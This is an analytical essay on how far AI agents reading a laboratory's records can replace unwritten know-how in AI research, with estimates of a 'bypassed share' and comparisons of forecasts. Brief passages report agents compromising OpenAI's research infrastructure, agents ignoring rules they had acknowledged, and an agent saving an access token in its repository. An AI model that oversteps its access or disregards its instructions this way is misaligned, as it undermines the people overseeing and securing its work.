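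An agent with access to a laboratory's records can still be misled by them. Suppose a team wrote a careful guide to its data format in spring and abandoned the format in summer. The guide may remain the longest and clearest document on the subject, so a search will put it first. The team knows it is obsolete, but nobody has written that on the page. An agent could discover this by checking which format last week's jobs used, if it had reason to doubt the guide.

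Agents may also leave some records out of date. When researchers stop posting in a help channel, an agent that searches it a year later will find solutions for machines the company has replaced. The newer answers will be in the logs of thousands of private sessions with agents. These logs will also contain the agents' mistakes, such as giving up on a method too early, as Prime Intellect's agents did with SOAP.

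When records contradict each other, an agent has to decide which to believe. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did this badly. One reviewing tool recommended accepting their early drafts, while the other tools and the agents' own reviewer were far less favourable. Both agents gave too much weight to the lenient tool and cited its recommendation in their final reports. A person who had used the tools a few times would have learned to discount the lenient one.

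Some contradictions are easy to resolve by checking the source. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours, but OpenAI itself wrote that one team had. A laboratory's archive must contain many summaries with errors like this, and an agent that reads only the summary will repeat the error.

An agent can also read the right instruction and later lose track of it. On long tasks, agents compress their earlier work to make room for more. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment acknowledged rules about exploration and length at the start and then ignored them, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. However, when a software fault wiped the TabPFN agent's working context 14 times and the other agent's five times, each agent resumed every time from its project files and a short summary of the error. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference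 in quality that they could attribute to the extra resets, which suggests the files held enough information for the agents to continue.

Some restrictions on access are deliberate. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provided containers for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and required the model to run in higher-security environments. The computing power allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

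OpenAI doesn't say whether these rules also limited which documents an agent could read. But the rules show that a laboratory may restrict its most capable model more tightly than weaker ones. If the same happens with internal records, the model best able to use the archive may have access to the least of it. Teams that keep secrets from one another for fear of leaks will have a similar reason to keep them from an agent that works for all of them. Agents can also be careless with secrets. In one of the NeurIPS runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

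## How large the bypassed share is, and what it means for timelines

No laboratory has published the comparison that would measure the bypassed share, so for now any figure is an estimate. Making one is useful because it shows which facts would change the answer most.

Each of the four kinds of know-how gets a weight w, which is its share, by importance, of everything a team must know. It also gets a chance a that an agent obtains it from the records. For that to happen, the know-how must be in the records, either stated or in traces, and the agent must find it and use it correctly. The bypassed share is then

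B = Σ w·a

### A worked example

The weights and chances in this table are invented. The last two columns show what B would be if the agent never obtained that kind of know-how, and if it always did.

| Kind of know-how | w | a | w·a | B if a = 0 | B if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Sayable but unrecorded | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Unrecognised | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
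| Strictly tacit | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 | | |

An agent that finds nine in ten of the relevant records and correctly uses nine in ten of those has about a 0.8 chance of correctly using a given piece of recorded knowledge. The chance for unrecorded knowledge is above zero because people's past jobs leave traces. The estimate for unrecognised knowledge is 0.5 because an agent that copies old code also copies the details nobody noticed.

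B depends most on how well the agent handles recorded knowledge. If the agent could not search the archive at all, B would fall from 0.55 to 0.11. The largest possible gain comes from sayable knowledge, which staff could state but have not recorded, and a laboratory can get some of that gain without a better model. If staff wrote down half of this knowledge, that half would move to the top row and B would rise to about 0.63. An agent that picked up everything strictly tacit would add only 0.09 to B.

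That last result depends on the low weight given to strictly tacit knowledge. Moving 0.2 of the weight from recorded to strictly tacit knowledge lowers B to 0.41. The published evidence doesn't rule out either a pessimist's or an optimist's estimate. A pessimist might choose weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20 and chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, which give a B of 0.26. An optimist might choose weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and chances of 0.95, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, which give a B of 0.84.

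The rapid improvement on OpenAI's debugging test suggests that the chance of bypassing recorded knowledge depends heavily on the model, and that any estimate of it will soon be out of date. A model can learn some unstated know-how from traces when it has many similar cases, as with the call-centre chats and the logs of small training runs. For strictly tacit knowledge, the closest evidence is the model that learned to pick the better of two research ideas, but nobody knows how much of that skill researchers could have put into words.

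The weights are much harder to estimate, because the public training logs contain examples of all four kinds but do not show how much each matters. A survey could start from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a task list modelled on the O*NET database, which describes about 1,000 American jobs. A laboratory could ask its staff what they had needed to know for each task on such a list, then check whether the records contained it. The survey would still miss unrecognised knowledge.

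### Why the bypassed share is not the speed-up

A bypassed share of 0.55 does not make research 55 per cent faster. To see how the two are related, treat B as the share of the work for which people no longer have to supply know-how. If agents do that share ten times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − B) + B/10)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems in which only some parts get faster. With B = 0.55, the work as a whole speeds up about 2.0 times, and with B = 0.9, about 5.3 times. At B = 0.55, even infinitely fast agents would raise the speedup only to 2.2, so a laboratory would gain far more by raising B than by speeding up its agents.

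The work that still needs people also takes up a larger share of the time, rising from 45 per cent of the original project to 89 per cent of the shortened one. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort.

Waiting for chips reduces the speed-up further. If a team spends 40 days of a 100-day project waiting for runs to finish, and the formula applies only to the other 60, the project takes about 70 days with B = 0.55 (1.4 times faster) and 51 days with B = 0.9 (1.9 times faster).

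We also can't work out B from a measured speed-up. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive guessed that coding models were making the work 15 to 20 per cent faster overall, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. The formula turns 20 per cent into a B of 0.19. But the models may have had the know-how and lacked the skill to use it, or people may have spent the time they saved checking the results.

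### When every decision has to be right

B is an average, and a training run can fail because of one bad decision. As OpenAI puts it, capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together". If a run depends on twenty independent decisions and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 82 per cent. So a gain in reliability that would hardly change B can more than double the number of successful runs.

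Early detection has the same effect as better decisions. Let r be the chance that a decision is right, and d the chance that the agent or a colleague catches and repairs a wrong one before it does much harm. The effective reliability is

r + (1 − r)d

An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and fixes four in five of its mistakes is effectively right 99 per cent of the time, which brings the chance of a successful run back up to 82 per cent.

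Mistakes are easy to repair when a short test or the first few hours of logs reveal them and the team has a checkpoint from before the damage. Marin's team had one when it found test questions in its training data, but still lost 32,000 steps. A fault that appears only at full size is harder to repair, and if it harms an ability that nobody tests, d is close to zero. Missing know-how can also make mistakes harder to catch, since an agent that does not know what a healthy loss curve looks like may not notice when something is wrong.

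The calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Most wrong decisions make a model slightly worse without ruining it. Mistakes also tend to cluster, as when an agent overlooks one chat thread that bears on five decisions. At the same average reliability, clustering leaves more runs with no mistakes.

### Who expects unwritten know-how to cause a delay

Few people who argue about when AI systems will automate AI research say how much of the delay they attribute to unwritten know-how. Those who do mention this know-how are often discussing different parts of the estimate.

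Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. One emphasised that a typical paper would leave out much of their work, which consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another described working out how a chip's hardware was designed in order to write faster code for it. Neither example shows that the knowledge is absent from internal records. Owen notes that models' training data lack many details of how to organise a run across many machines, but says it is "unclear whether this is a major obstacle".

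A third participant distinguished between a model that has seen examples of a task in training and one that receives the documentation a human colleague would get. For new research, the documentation matters more because the training data are unlikely to contain suitable examples. A fourth doubted that supplying more material would help much, since being able to process a long text is "orthogonal to your ability to actually use that context". This doubt concerns the chance, a, for recorded knowledge. It was a fair description of models in August 2024, but it is somewhat weaker now that models can find most of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test.

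*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants expected rapid automation, and others expected an early plateau. Parts of the report support each view. It describes many useful tasks as "messy", partly because they depend on a lot of context, and says that AI systems cannot accumulate information or skills over time as people do. But it also says that frontier companies are much better placed to collect data on their own research than on other industries. According to the report, a realistic test of advanced research ability would probably need "records of past experiments" as well as code and datasets, which suggests that Toner and colleagues expect an agent to need information from those records.

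They also found that each camp could explain away evidence against its view. The claim that there is a tacit barrier is easier to protect in this way than most, because whenever an agent learns something from the records, a defender can reply that the knowledge was never really tacit. To avoid this, the defender would have to say in advance which tasks an agent with full access to the records will still fail.

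Forecasters have come closer to quantifying the delay. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any of the coding in AI research, much faster and more cheaply than the best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the date when they expected AI systems to reach the top of a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their median estimates for the gaps most relevant to know-how, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

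| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills specific to frontier AI development | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied tests, only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Other difficulties, including unknown ones | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Median arrival by this method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

The specialised skills are those a system would still need to work on a company's actual projects once it could handle similar ones elsewhere. All the forecasters thought a system would acquire them in less than three months, because training a model for a specific use is usually quick and the benchmark tasks already resemble the real work. FutureSearch's later date comes from other gaps. Even tripling its estimate for specialised skills would add only about five months to a forecast whose 80 per cent range runs from 2026 to beyond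 2050.

However, some know-how is hidden in the other rows. An agent in a large codebase has to learn its unwritten conventions, and an agent with a vague description of the goal has to work out what its colleagues want. If all of the first three rows counted as know-how, the delay would be about 11 months for Lifland, 6 for Jurkovic and 32 for FutureSearch. These figures are too high, because the two added rows also cover ordinary programming and planning skill. The forecast also excludes choosing research ideas and setting priorities, where strictly tacit knowledge may matter most. Lifland and Jurkovic did, however, expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a typical frontier researcher.

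Lifland and Jurkovic say the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and Lifland admitted that he might be underestimating work that is hard even to describe as tasks. He moved his median for this method to 2030 in May 2025, and they replaced the whole model that December. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion of the scenario that the forecast accompanied, objects that people keep discovering new gaps after AI systems close the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real work. The objection applies to unrecognised knowledge, because forecasters cannot list gaps they do not know about.

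A more sceptical forecast treats context separately. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research rejects Anthropic's prediction but expects that by then AI may be making research engineering at frontier companies about twice as fast. It also expects agents to succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a full working day for an engineer at the company who "doesn't have that much context on the specific task". An engineer with that context might need only two hours. An agent could therefore meet this forecast and still seem slow to the people who know the project best.

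### Learning on the job

Others argue that access to documents is not enough, because employees become valuable through months of correction and practice. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, gives the example of his video editors, who gradually learn his taste and his audience's. He has tried language models on simpler tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript, and rates their work at perhaps seven out of ten. He still hires people because he has no comparable way to help a model improve at the job over time.

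He does not think access is the problem. He points out that an AI "can read your entire Slack and your drive in minutes", and asks why companies still prefer human recruits. This is a good question for anyone who expects a high bypassed share. Part of the answer may be that most companies' records contain few of the corrections that employees learn from.

Amodei replied that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model could get from reading the code what a new employee would take six months to learn. Both accept that records can replace much of this learning in programming, but they disagree about how far other work resembles programming.

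Their exchange does not settle the question for the rest of AI research, because a codebase contains the choices a team made but often not its reasons. Amodei also said that a model can learn from a million tokens, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. A laboratory's archive is far larger, so an agent must still pick out the right part. He described a future system that would learn to edit Patel's videos by studying past edits and by asking Patel and his staff questions. Whatever it learned by asking would not count towards the bypassed share.

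Amodei thought researchers had a good chance of finding a way, within a year or two, for models to learn continually on the job. He sells models, so he has an interest in sounding confident. Until models can learn this way, saving people's corrections for later agents would work for facts and simple preferences, but would help less with skills that people acquire only through practice. The Cosmos Institute considers those skills essential to frontier science.

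### Do high salaries show that the knowledge is tacit?

AI laboratories pay very large sums to hire individual researchers. Someone might conclude that their knowledge cannot be written down, since a company would be unlikely to pay so much for a person if a document were enough.

A researcher who moves to a competitor remembers which data mixture worked and which promising idea wasted three months. Both facts may be in her old employer's experiment tracker, but her new employer cannot read it. The new employer is therefore paying partly for unpublished facts she remembers, just as visitors to successful laser groups came home with facts as well as skills.

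Companies also pay researchers for things other than knowledge. If a researcher directs $1 billion of computing and uses it 5 per cent better than the next candidate would, she is worth an extra $50 million, whatever the reason for her better choices. Hiring her may also attract other researchers and weaken a competitor.

Her old employer's counteroffer is more informative. The company already has the facts in its records, so if it matches the competitor's offer, it must value something else about her or want to keep the facts from the competitor. One could also look at how the value of recruits changes. If companies were paying mainly for facts, a second recruit from the same team should be worth much less than the first, and both should lose value as training recipes change. Both effects should be weaker if companies were paying for judgement.

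Even evidence that companies pay for judgement would not prove that the judgement rests on tacit knowledge, because some researchers may simply be better at having new ideas. Whether AI systems can match those researchers would then depend on the systems' general ability, and no archive would settle that question.

### Do new methods outrun the records?

Records describe methods that a laboratory has already tried. If the next model needs different methods, the archive may be a year out of date when an agent needs it most. One participant raised a related worry with Owen, saying that frontier work involves methods that never worked on small models but do work at very large scale. Whoever runs the research will have few runs of such methods to learn from.

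However, the staff lack this know-how too, because nobody can know how a new method behaves before anyone has tried it. People and agents both have to run experiments. People may still start with better intuitions from earlier work, but that advantage is narrower than the one claimed in the argument.

Agents that run experiments also record them. Their commands, plans and results are already text, and the laboratory can save them, including the failures that a busy engineer would not bother to write up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a third of the needed know-how is new with each model, and an agent obtains 55 per cent of the old part. If people run the new experiments and record little, so that the agent obtains only 20 per cent of the new part, B falls to 0.43. If agents run them and keep good notes, so that later agents obtain 70 per cent of the new part, B rises to 0.60.

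One of Owen's participants argued that researchers doing genuinely new work need to write the code themselves, because "seeing all the decisions you have to make" helps them find out later what went wrong. When an agent writes the code, the agent makes those decisions. If it doesn't write them down, the next agent and the researcher who has to interpret the result must work without them.

The work may also change. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI systems cannot yet make. Agents would not be doing this work, so they would leave no logs of it. The archive for each new kind of work would start empty and fill only as people wrote down what they did or began handing the work to agents.
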